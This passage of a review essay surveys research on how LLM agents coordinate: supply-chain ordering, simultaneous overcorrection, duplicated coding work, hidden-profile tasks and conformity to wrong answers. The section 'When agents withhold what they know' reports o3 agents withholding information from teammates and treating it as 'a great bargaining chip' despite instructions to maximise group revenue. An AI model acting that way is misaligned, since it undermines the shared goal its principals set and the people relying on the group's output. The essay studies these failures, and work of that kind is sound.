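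Some of the conflict comes from different significance thresholds. Zhang and colleagues required a *p*-value below 0.01. Jiang and colleagues found that order variance fell with all four of their models, but only the result for DeepSeek-V3 would meet that threshold. The others had *p*-values between 0.018 and 0.044. Zhang and colleagues also ran only 11 teams per condition, so they were less likely to detect a modest benefit.

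The evidence supports sharing live demand data when demand may shift, but it doesn't support sharing as much data as possible. None of these experiments gave the same model each kind of stock data while keeping its instructions fixed, so they can't settle the disagreement.

### Messages and negotiation

Agents can also send one another messages in their own words. In a game from *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), four agents run a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier for 12 periods. Each agent can post a short message every period, which the others see before their next decision. Amar tested three small models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna) on three sequences of customer demand, with and without a fire that stops the supplier's production.

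Although most messages shared information about the agents' own orders, stock or forecasts, all three models amplified swings in demand. Retailers' orders varied 7 to 25 times as much as customer demand on average, and suppliers' production 13 to 179 times as much. A simple program that ordered whatever its customer had ordered produced almost no amplification except at the supplier during the fire.

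The agents created most of the swings by ordering in batches. Two of the models ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions, then placed several large orders, although the game has no fixed cost per order that would make this worthwhile. Customers bought only about 9 to 15 units per period, so even modest batches produce a high ratio. The agents ordered erratically even though they exchanged much more than their decisions. Amar did not run the game without messages, so it is unknown whether the messages reduced the swings.

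Amar's repeated runs are also independent evidence of agent bullwhip. With the same demand, prompts and settings, the variance ratio at one GPT-6 Luna factory was 6.9 in one run and 113 in another, and at a supplier it was 8 in one run and 134 in another. The fire seemed to make almost no difference to the factory's average ratio in the first set of runs, but in the second it seemed to multiply it by about six.

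Technical failures can also look like bad decisions. In the first set, 22 of the DeepSeek model's 288 calls failed, and the program recorded each failure as an order of zero.

Agents that negotiate can agree on a joint plan as well as share information. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) reports that Jannelli and colleagues found that negotiating agents can reduce the bullwhip effect. This evidence is promising but thin, and an experiment would also need to separate the effect of reaching an agreement from the effect of the information agents exchange while negotiating. Agents rarely tried to coordinate in Amar's games, where a keyword search flagged only 13 messages from all three models as attempts.

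### When every stage prepares for the same storm

Joo and colleagues tested more recent models in a chain with an overseas factory, an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer. Each agent saw only its own company's records and any public warnings. The agents knew the range of customer demand and were told in their prompts to minimize the whole chain's cost.

In normal weather, none of the four models amplified demand on average at any stage, so sharing only decisions need not cause a bullwhip effect when agents understand demand well enough. Stable orders did not keep costs low for the Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents, which held so much stock that their chain cost 77% more than one run by a simple ordering rule.

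Joo and colleagues then added a typhoon that had a 50% chance of closing the importer's port for three days. In half of their comparison, all four companies received a warning a week before the storm's expected landfall. Four days later, an update raised the chance of closure to 70% or lowered it to 30%. The port normally handles 4 units a day, so a closure would hold up 12 units. With a 50% chance of closure, the expected shortage at the first warning was 6 units.

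With the simple rule, the importer gained a little by adding about half the expected shortage to its target stock. This lowered the average cost by 6.3 over 1,000 demand sequences, compared with a normal cost of about 594. When the importer alone added the full expected shortage, the average cost stayed about the same. When all four companies added it, the average cost rose by 62.8. Before the closure, the retailer and the wholesaler drew stock away from the importer, the company that the port closure would cut off.

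The language-model agents faced ten of the same demand sequences. The table compares the agents with a chain in which only the importer adds the full expected shortage. The figures for extra orders cover cases where the update raised the chance of closure. The last column averages over all possible courses of the storm, weighted by probability.

| Chain | Cost in normal weather | Extra orders, as a multiple of the simple rule's | Change in expected cost due to the warning |
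|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 593 | 1 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 0.9 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 1.8 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 3.3 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 2.4 | +169 |

The increases for the two Claude models were statistically significant and occurred on all ten demand sequences, but those for the two GPT models could be due to chance. Even when the port did close, the warning did not measurably lower any of the four chains' costs.

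Sonnet's chain lost the most, although Opus's ordered more extra stock during the warning. Sonnet's wholesaler kept placing larger orders during the closure, when the importer could not restock. When the update correctly pointed to a closure, the importer's backlog was three times as large as without a warning. Sonnet agents also gave goods on order at most 27% of the weight they gave to stock, while the other models gave them 47% to 90%.

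One Sonnet retailer said its order was meant "to build a small buffer" against the possible closure. This is sensible for a single company but harmful when every company does it. The retailer could not see whether the importer was already preparing. But its prompt gave the port's location and included a request to consider the whole chain's costs, so a better reasoner with the same information could have left the extra stock to the importer.

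## Decisions made at the same time: overshooting, collisions and duplicated work

In the typhoon experiment, the importer's extra orders did little harm on their own, but costs rose when all four companies prepared for the storm at once. Agents that act at the same time often run into this problem because each responds to a situation that the others are about to change. They overshoot if their combined correction is too large, and collide if they choose the same option when they needed different ones.

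### Four firms that overshoot

The economist R. D. Theocharis described a simple case in 1960, using a model of competition that Antoine Augustin Cournot had published in 1838. Suppose several identical firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is $120 minus $1 for every unit that the firms produce in total. If the other firms together produce *R* units, a firm that produces *q* units earns *q* × (120 − *R* − *q*), which is highest when

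*q* = 60 − *R*/2.

Each firm sees what the others last produced, expects them to produce the same again, and sets its own output to 60 minus half of their total. With four firms, the balanced output is 24 each. The other three then produce 72, and 60 minus half of 72 is 24, so no firm wants to change.

Suppose all four start at 20. Each sees the others producing 60 and raises its output to 30. Each then sees the others producing 90 and cuts its output to 15. In the next round each produces 37.5, and the firms lose $30 on every unit. Three rounds later, the rule gives a negative output, so they produce nothing, and from then on they alternate between 60 units each and none.

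The outcome depends on how many firms there are.

| Number of firms | Balanced output of each | Output of each, starting from 20 | Gap from balance is multiplied each round by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 20, 50, 35, 42.5, 38.75 … | −0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 20, 40, 20, 40, 20 … | −1 |
| 4 | 24 | 20, 30, 15, 37.5, 3.75 … | −1.5 |

When firms all adjust their output at the same time, the output of two firms settles at a steady level, that of three swings up and down forever, and that of four swings more and more widely until it hits zero. If every firm produces one unit too many, each firm sees *n* − 1 extra units from the others and cuts its own output by half that number. With four firms, each one cuts 1.5 units to correct an excess of one.

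The firms are rational only in a narrow sense, since anyone who had watched a few rounds would stop expecting the others to repeat themselves. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) therefore studies markets that mix such firms with more sophisticated ones, including firms that go straight to the balanced output. In the example, if one of the four firms always produces 24, the other three still swing forever, but if two do, the remaining two settle down. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) shows that when firms decide by different methods, adding competitors can make a market stable under a wider range of conditions.

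### Two ways to stop the swings

The firms could tell one another how strongly they react. Each would report that it produces half a unit less for every extra unit the others produce. After the first round, every firm has also seen each rival produce 30 in response to a combined output of 60 from the others. From these two facts, it can work out the whole response rule, which is 60 minus half of what the others produce. Each firm can then find the output that fits everyone's rule by solving *q* = 60 − 3*q*/2. The answer is 24, and all four can move there at once.

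This works only if every firm does the calculation and expects the others to do it too. If only one firm moves to 24, the other three firms' output keeps swinging. One round later, each firm can work out the figure of one half without the message, because it has seen each rival cut its output from 30 to 15 when the other firms' combined output rose from 60 to 90. A message would be more useful if the firms' costs or customers kept changing, because past responses would then be a poor guide to future ones.

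The other repair, which needs no message, is for each firm to move only part of the way from its current output to the output it prefers. If all four firms start at 20, prefer 30 and move 40% of the way, each reaches 24 and they are in balance after one round. With the same 40% step, firms that start from different outputs still reach the right total, 96, after one round, and the differences between their outputs shrink by a fifth in each round.

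The 40% step works this quickly because it is exactly the right size for four firms. With ten firms, the same step makes the swings grow by a fifth each round. A 20% step works for ten firms and also for four, though the four would move more gradually, from 20 to 22, 23 and 23.5. Agents that use this brake therefore need to know roughly how many others are reacting. Otherwise they have to take smaller steps and adapt more slowly to real changes in conditions. The spending caps on ordering agents are a cruder version of the same brake.

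### Language-model agents correct too much

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) tested four models in a game with a similar structure. Between two and 17 players each submit a number, and the group succeeds when the numbers add up to a hidden target. Players cannot talk or see one another's numbers. After each round, they all learn whether the total was too high or too low and, in half of the games, by how much. If three players learn that the total is 25 too low and each raises their own number by 25, they overshoot the target by 50.

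When players knew the size of the error, human groups corrected about 77% of it on average, while groups of model agents corrected about 139%. The models also kept changing their numbers as they got close to the target, whereas people increasingly left theirs alone. No model agent kept the same number for an entire game, but 19% of people in groups of ten or more did, which steadied the group in the same way as the firms that always produce 24.

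Knowing the size of the error helped people at every group size, but it often made the models do worse. In small groups that learned only whether the total was too high or too low, however, models that reasoned step by step finished faster than people, in about seven or eight rounds rather than nine. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may overreact less.

### A book for $23.7 million

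Simultaneous reactions can also push a group steadily in one direction. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were each asking more than $1.7 million for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Used copies started at $35.54. Eisen tracked the prices, worked out how the sellers' programs set them, and described his findings in a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces as *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

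Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's. Some hours later, the other program set its price at 1.270589 times that new price. The product of the two multipliers is about 1.268, so both prices rose by 27% a day. At that rate, a price of $135 takes about seven weeks to reach $23.7 million. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day, the first seller cut its price to $106.23, and the second program then set its price at $134.97.

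Each rule made some sense on its own. Undercutting a rival by a fraction of a percent wins buyers who look for the lowest price. Eisen guessed that the other seller had no copy and would have to buy its rival's to fill an order, so its price had to cover that cost.

Each program received only the other's price. If either owner had known both multipliers, they could have found the problem with a single multiplication, but someone would still have had to change a rule, because no price above zero satisfies both. If the programs had moved only part of the way to their target prices each day, prices would have climbed more slowly but would not have stopped. A maximum price would have stopped the climb, and a seller can set one without knowing anything about the other seller.

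### Why copies of one model collide

Agents that are alike are at a disadvantage when they have to make different choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an early experiment in which 30 agents using the same model started work on a game at the same moment. Each had to name its branch, a separate line of work within the shared code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". If the 30 agents had picked at random from 1,000 names, the chance of at least two matching would have been about 36%.

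Anthropic attributes this to agents being "low variance". People bring different habits and experiences to a choice, but copies of a model differ only in the information and tools they have. Copies with the same information and tools tend to do the same thing, even when the range of options is huge.

More careful reasoning will not necessarily help. An agent might foresee that the others will choose the obvious name and switch to its second choice, but copies that reason the same way will all switch to the same second choice. Learning each other's response rules would help these agents little, because they all use the same one. They need something that differs between them, such as a random or assigned number. If each agent added a unique number to the branch name, no two names would match.

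Using different models would reduce this similarity, but independently developed agents have difficulty coordinating without preparation. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models struggled to do so even in very simple settings, largely because they understood the problem poorly and reasoned weakly about their partner's beliefs.

Similar agents also duplicate work. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

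In another of the company's experiments, agents submitted jobs through a shared queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Asking more often helps an agent if the others don't do the same, so this is partly a conflict of interest, like the one between the fishing companies. Computer networks often reduce such congestion by making each program wait for a random time after a failure, and longer after each further failure. The longer waits reduce the number of requests, and the randomness makes programs less likely to retry at the same time.

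Anthropic suggests that agents could agree on good practice in a central forum, though it expects this to depend on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. It expects agents in real use to act less alike than these did, since they will have different backgrounds and use models from more than one company.

### Unstated decisions in software teams

Coding agents can collide in a subtler way, because code contains many choices that nobody announces. In June 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against teams of parallel agents for this reason. *Context Engineering* (2025) reports that Cognition based its argument on the principles that agents should share full records of their work instead of individual messages, and that "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results".

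*Cognition / Devin* retells the company's example of an agent that splits the job of building a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird between two helpers. One builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros. The other builds a bird that doesn't look like it belongs in a game. The main agent then has to combine the two.

Giving both helpers everything the main agent knows only partly solves the problem. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) explains that helpers working in parallel still clash over style and interfaces or write the same code twice, because neither can see what the other is deciding. Cognition therefore recommended a single agent that works through the task in sequence.

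The company has since softened its position. Cognition (2026) announced in April that it had built a few multi-agent arrangements into Devin. It says "a narrower class works", in which several agents contribute ideas but code is written in a single sequence. In one example, an agent reviews another's code. According to ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale*, the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes, 58% of them severe. These are Cognition's figures for its own product, and they don't measure how the agents would perform if they all wrote code at once.

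### What happens when two agents write code at once

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 652 tasks based on real software projects. In each task, two agents must each add a different feature to the same code. The features are compatible, but building them usually means changing overlapping code. Each agent sees only its own assignment and works on its own copy of the code, although the two can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge their changes, and the pair succeeds only if both features pass their tests.

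Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent adds another feature that can fail, some of this decline would occur without any coordination problem. But if features failed independently, the result for two agents would imply success rates of about 57% for three and 47% for four, both higher than the observed rates.

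Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts, which occur when two sets of changes alter the same lines, but did not significantly raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what they build. In one case, two agents correctly divided up the lines but never discussed which values their code should use, so the combined code failed even though their changes merged without conflict.

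The researchers also examined 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly described its work, but its partner did not use the information. Another 32% involved promises that an agent broke or that its partner had no way to check, and the remaining 26% were failures to communicate.

The gap between one agent and two has narrowed with a newer model, though the software around the agents also changed. In a May update using GPT-5.5, CooperBench (2026) reports that one agent passed 56% of the tasks and two equal partners passed 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. This time the partners could copy each other's code as they worked. In 32% of pairs, both partners ended up with identical code, which usually meant that they had kept one feature and lost the other.

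The absolute rates are probably too low. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken, and on the rest, two equal partners bound by enforced working rules passed 79.1%. On the 47 tasks that allowed a comparison with the same model working alone, the pair passed 28 and the single agent passed 26. This shows that pairs need not do worse, but the difference is too small to show that they do better.

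### Missing information or poor use of it

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) varied what the agents knew and when they acted, which helps separate the causes. In its "contradictory" tasks, the two requests call for different changes to the same piece of code, but a careful programmer can satisfy both. In its "complementary" tasks, the requests call for two pieces of code that have to work together. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 agents satisfied both requests.

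| Arrangement | Contradictory tasks | Complementary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, with messages and agreed checkpoints | 22% | 71% |
| Two at once, with messages and each other's requests | 56% | 83% |
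| One after the other | 54% | 77% |

In 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks when two agents worked at the same time, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of combining the two passed both sets of tests.

The sixth row suggests that the agents mainly lacked knowledge of each other's assignments. Once they had the exact text of both requests, they did almost as well as a single agent, although they used more than twice as much computation on the contradictory tasks. They were also told to solve both problems together, which may account for some of the gain. Agents given only a messaging channel could have shared their assignments themselves. Their messages were usually about the right things, but the agents often read them too late, or agreed on a design and then didn't carry it out.

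Working in turn recovered most of the loss at almost the same cost as working at once. It would also steady the four firms' output. If they adjusted in turn, starting from 20 each, they would produce 30, 25, 22.5 and 21.25, a total of 98.75 compared with the balanced total of 96. Each firm would respond to the changes already made, so they would not all correct the same error.

Turn-taking can also fail, because the second agent sometimes overwrites the first one's work. Mediratta and colleagues found that showing the second agent the history of earlier edits increased overwriting from 15% to 30% of hand-offs. Agents often compared the other agent's labelled edits with their own request and removed them as mistakes. Without the labels, they sometimes treated the same code as part of the existing program and built on it. Turn-taking also becomes impractical when hundreds of agents share a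 codebase, because each has to wait for all the others.

### Dividing the work or agreeing before acting

A planner can avoid many of these collisions before work begins. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a scheduling problem. In its approach, agents that run at the same time work on separate parts of the code, and a change to a shared interface is merged before the code that depends on it. This works only as far as someone can predict which parts each job will touch.

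Agents sometimes divide the work without a planner. In Anthropic's experiments with groups that built a game together, agents running older models often changed the same files and then abandoned the conflicting changes. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts because each agent mostly edited its own files. Sonnet 5 agents were the only ones that often worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes.

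Another option is to put one agent in charge of combining the results. In the CooperBench update, teams with a leader passed 61% to 62% of the tasks, compared with 56% for a single agent and 51% for equal partners. The leader finished its own feature, added the other agent's, and retested the combined result. The shared notes and task list also mattered. In a smaller test, the team passed 31 of 50 tasks with both, 20 of 48 without the task list, and 15 of 46 without the notes. The leader's extra work made the median task take about a minute longer than with equal partners.

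Agents that work on separate files can still conflict if their jobs depend on the same changing facts. Suppose one agent has to repair every server that runs a faulty program, while another has to set up a new server by copying one of them. The first agent lists the servers before the new one exists, and the second copies a server before the first repairs it. Both agents complete their jobs, but the new server runs the faulty program. This could not have happened if either agent had finished before the other started.

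*CoAct* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by separating looking from acting. Agents can search and read independently, and they write short messages about what they find to a shared memory. They jointly choose any action that would change something before one of them takes it. Because the group settles what to do first, agents don't have to reveal how they would respond to other conditions.

In tests on mathematics, web research, financial analysis and customer assistance, *CoAct* did better than a single agent, parallel agents that could not communicate, and agents that exchanged messages without this structure. It also used communication more efficiently than free-form discussion. Some of its advantage over a single agent could come from having more agents search. Adding agents beyond a small team or using a more capable model did not always improve the results.

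## Whether sharing reasons and evidence is enough

Coding agents that could message each other did little better than agents that could not, until each also had the exact text of the other's request. Being able to talk therefore does not guarantee success, and much may depend on whether agents share opinions, arguments for those opinions, or the evidence itself.

### How two agents can agree and both miss the answer

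Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people who start with the same beliefs must assign the same probability to an event if their probabilities are common knowledge, even if they rest on quite different evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their probabilities and trust each other are in this position.

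The proof is short. The first person must hold the same opinion, say 70%, in every situation that the two people's common knowledge leaves open, because otherwise that opinion would not be common knowledge. The event's overall probability across these situations is therefore 70%. The same reasoning applies to the second person's opinion, and since the event has only one overall probability, the two opinions are equal.

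Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at first. One person tosses it once, gets heads, and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these opinions, each can infer the other's toss, and both settle on 1/2. But someone who got three heads in four tosses would also say 2/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, they can't tell how much evidence the other has, and they may have to exchange revised opinions several times before they agree.

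*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that two agents who start with the same prior and repeatedly tell each other their updated opinions will always come to agree if the possible evidence is finite. However, the opinion they agree on can differ from the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence.

In an example from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. Both types are equally likely in each case, and the order and the delivery are independent, so each agent puts the chance of a match at 50% whatever it sees. They agree at once and have nothing left to discuss, although combining what they know would tell them for certain whether the customer got the right part.

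Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis add that such cases are rare. Suppose the warehouse delivers round connectors 60% of the time. The first agent now reports 60% if the customer ordered a round one and 40% if not, so the second agent can infer the order and work out the answer. In theory, any rate other than 50% is enough, but in practice agents round their numbers. If the warehouse delivers round connectors 50.2% of the time, the first agent's opinion is either 50.2% or 49.8%, and it will probably report either as 50%. The second agent also has to know how often the warehouse delivers each type.

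Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, showed that agents who nearly agree are also close to the answer that their pooled evidence supports, provided their evidence overlaps so that each piece is worth less to someone who already has the other. The two connector types are the opposite case, because neither is useful on its own but together they settle the answer.

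### What probabilities leave out

Chu and Shen tested both kinds of evidence with language models. In one task, three agents each had a private sensor reading about a machine, right 70% of the time, and all three saw the same inspection result. The researchers combined the agents' probabilities with a formula that counted the shared inspection only once. This gave exactly the right joint probability for every pattern of readings, so sharing the readings themselves would not have improved the result.

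In the other task, one agent knew a customer's requirements and the other knew a product's specifications. Combining their probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while giving a model the underlying facts produced the right answer in all 60. The two Qwen models reported exactly the probabilities that their evidence justified, so better reasoning about that evidence could not have closed the gap.

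Agents that share facts have to choose which ones to send. In a third task, one agent held a manual of yes-or-no decisions for up to 64 error codes, and only the other agent knew which code had come up. Under a tight limit on message length, the pair got 74 of 100 answers right when the first agent sent as much of the manual as would fit, and all 100 right when the second agent asked about its code first. Asking no longer had an advantage when a compact encoding let the whole manual fit.

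Agents can also misuse a complete message. The larger Qwen model had all 1,024 entries in the manual but still got 3 of 25 answers wrong. It made no mistakes when the researchers let it reason for up to eight times as long.

### Hidden profiles

People often fail to share the facts that matter most. Psychologists have studied this since 1985 with the hidden profile, a group task in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option and facts held by single members reveal the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) presents HiddenBench, a test for language models built from 65 such tasks.

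In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. The facts they all know make West City and East Town look better than North Hill, where a mudslide blocks the walking trails and the school offers little privacy. Each agent also knows one more fact:

- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
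- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which also has a driveway. As with the connectors, neither fact in a pair means much without the other, so an agent has little reason to think its own fact is important.

Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 generated most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved with all the facts but rarely with only their own. This selection means that groups usually start out wrong, but it doesn't explain why discussion helped them so little. Gemini 2.5 Pro groups did best, at 67%, and GPT-5 nano groups did not improve after discussion. People's accuracy on three of the tasks rose from 12.5% to 38.5%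 after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

To locate the problem, the researchers tried several changes to how GPT-4.1 groups discussed the same three tasks. Single GPT-4.1 agents with all the facts were right 73% of the time.

| Change to the discussion | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| An extra agent summarises what the others have disclosed | 10% |
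| The prompt tells agents that they may know different facts | 37% |
| The prompt tells agents to share everything they know | 47% |
| One of the four agents has instructions to dissent | 49% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts in the first round | 97% |

The agents could use the facts once they had them. Li, Naito and Shirado conclude that agents fail to consider what others might know but have not said, and settle too early on what the shared facts suggest. Three tasks are too few to rank the milder remedies, but the gap between asking for disclosure and enforcing it is very large. Talking for longer did not reliably help, as accuracy was 23% after 15 rounds and 13% after 20.

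Larger groups tended to gain less from discussion. It raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although the larger groups had only five tasks each. One possible reason is that more people have to speak up. If each critical fact is shared with probability 0.7, independently of the others, a group shares all of three facts 34% of the time but all of seven only 8% of the time.

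Groups of newer models can avoid this failure. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as job candidates or investments, in 400 episodes per model. Single agents with all the facts chose the better option almost every time. For most Claude models, a majority of the group voted for it in only 17% to 36% of episodes, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. But groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose it in about 85% of episodes.

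Anthropic found that performance on this test rose with model intelligence. Li, Naito and Shirado found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well groups of that model did. Anthropic compared models from a single company, which may make the pattern easier to see, and the best model it tested is newer than any in HiddenBench.

### When agents withhold what they know

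Agents in a hidden-profile task may not realise that their private facts matter. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed this difficulty by having agents ask for exactly what they needed. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information. A public directory listed who held each piece. Requesting and sending were free, senders kept a copy of whatever they sent, and every agent was instructed to maximise the group's total revenue.

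A simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request completed about 204 tasks. The table shows each model's result as a percentage of that figure. To separate unwillingness from incompetence, the researchers also ran versions in which software did part of the work. In some, software made all the requests, and agents had to decide what to send. In others, software answered all the requests, and agents only had to ask and submit their work.

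| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 did worse than the weaker o3-mini, although it performed almost perfectly when it didn't have to share information. Its private notes suggest that it treated information as something to trade. In 39% of them, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote nothing of the kind. Such notes may not give the real reasons for a decision, but here they fit what the agents did.

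The evidence of deliberate withholding is weaker for o3-mini. When its agents made their own requests, they answered about 95% of the requests they received. The group's output collapsed only when software made the requests, and the large number of automatic requests may have changed how the agents behaved.

Paying agents a bonus of a tenth of a task's value for each piece they shared nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of what was possible. Telling agents the best policy (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit immediately) raised o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5 mini's. Hiding the other agents' earnings helped most of the weaker groups but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%. Being able to communicate and having a shared goal were therefore not enough for some of these models, even though no agent could gain by not sharing.

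Agents may also withhold negative results, so others may explore the same dead ends. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) describes agents that searched for solutions under a prompt that explicitly allowed them to withhold results from one another. When a check came out negative, Qwen agents disclosed the result 35% to 53% of the time and GPT agents 69% to 84% of the time. Agents with stricter instructions might disclose more.

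### Bare answers compared with reasons

Several experiments measure what reasons add by changing only the message agents receive. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer exam questions independently and saved the answers. Each agent then reconsidered its answer after seeing only another agent's answer, that answer with its full reasoning, or nothing. The table covers pairs in which exactly one agent was initially right.

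| Questions | Wrong answers corrected, answer only | Wrong answers corrected, with reasoning | Right answers kept, answer only | Right answers kept, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (MedQA) | 39% | 80% | 80% | 42% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 39% | 81% | 63% | 35% |
| Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 39% | 51% | 71% | 52% |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 56% | 75% | 63% | 47% |

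Sharing reasoning made agents much more willing to follow the other agent, whether or not that agent was right. If the other agent is right in half the pairs, sharing reasoning raised overall accuracy by 7 points on school science and by 1 or 2 on medicine and graduate science, but lowered it by 3 on arithmetic. A larger Qwen model showed the same pattern on the two question sets researchers gave it.

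These small gains can disappear when a group votes. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, using five GPT-4o agents and 4,900 questions. When the agents disagreed, each one reconsidered under three conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasons. Individual accuracy on the disputed questions was 42.2% alone, 44.5% with answers, and 45.9% with answers and reasons.

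The majority's accuracy over all the questions was 77.35% both when agents reconsidered alone and when they saw reasons. Compared with reconsidering alone, seeing reasons corrected the majority's answer on 107 questions, made it wrong on another 107, and used 57% more text. Agents who reconsidered alone changed 37% of their answers on disputed questions. Had the researchers not tested this condition, they might have credited discussion with an improvement that didn't require it.

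Reasons can also persuade agents to abandon a right answer. In 487 cases, an agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and when it saw the others' answers, but switched to another agent's answer when it saw their reasons. The agent went from wrong to right in 146 of these cases, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175.

Hao and colleagues gave agents the same wrong answer in different forms to see what makes a wrong message persuasive. They chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the differences between forms are more informative than the overall rates.

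| What the other agent offers | GPT-4o adopts the wrong answer | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| A claim that the answer is correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| General text that does not solve the problem | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87% | 37% | 54% |

The plausible argument was the most persuasive form for all three models. It was also the longest, so its length may explain some of the effect.

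Models can be less likely to adopt a wrong answer when others state it with great certainty, and slightly more likely when others add a short reason. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 models on questions they had first answered correctly alone. Each model then learned that four others favoured the same wrong answer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, models switched to the wrong answer 22.8% of the time when the others simply stated it, 18.6% when they expressed great certainty, and 24.9% when they added a one-line reason. On short factual questions, the figures were 71.0%, 58.3% and 74.2%.

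A single line of reasoning added much less here than full arguments did in the other two experiments, perhaps because it gave the models less to follow. The wrong answers in this test were also scripted, so the certainty they expressed was only wording and had none of the value of the accurate probabilities in Chu and Shen's sensor task.

Models that change their answers often adopt the other agent's conclusion. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), wrong messages overturned up to 32% of the answers agents would have got right without a message. In 94% of the harmful cases the researchers examined, the agent copied the wrong answer from the message.

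Reasons seem to add so little in these experiments because every agent sees the same exam question. A message can contain a better argument, but not a fact that the receiver had no way to know. In a hidden-profile task, agents start with different facts, so a message can supply one that the receiver lacks. Full disclosure in such a task raised accuracy from 23% to 97%. Results from debates over exam questions are therefore a poor guide to what agents with different evidence could gain by sharing it.

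### Resisting errors without ignoring corrections

Making agents harder to mislead usually makes them harder to correct too. Hussain and Nielbo measured this trade-off with two rates. Resistance is how often a model keeps a right answer when the others unanimously favour a wrong one. Receptivity is how often it gives up a wrong answer when the others unanimously favour the right one.

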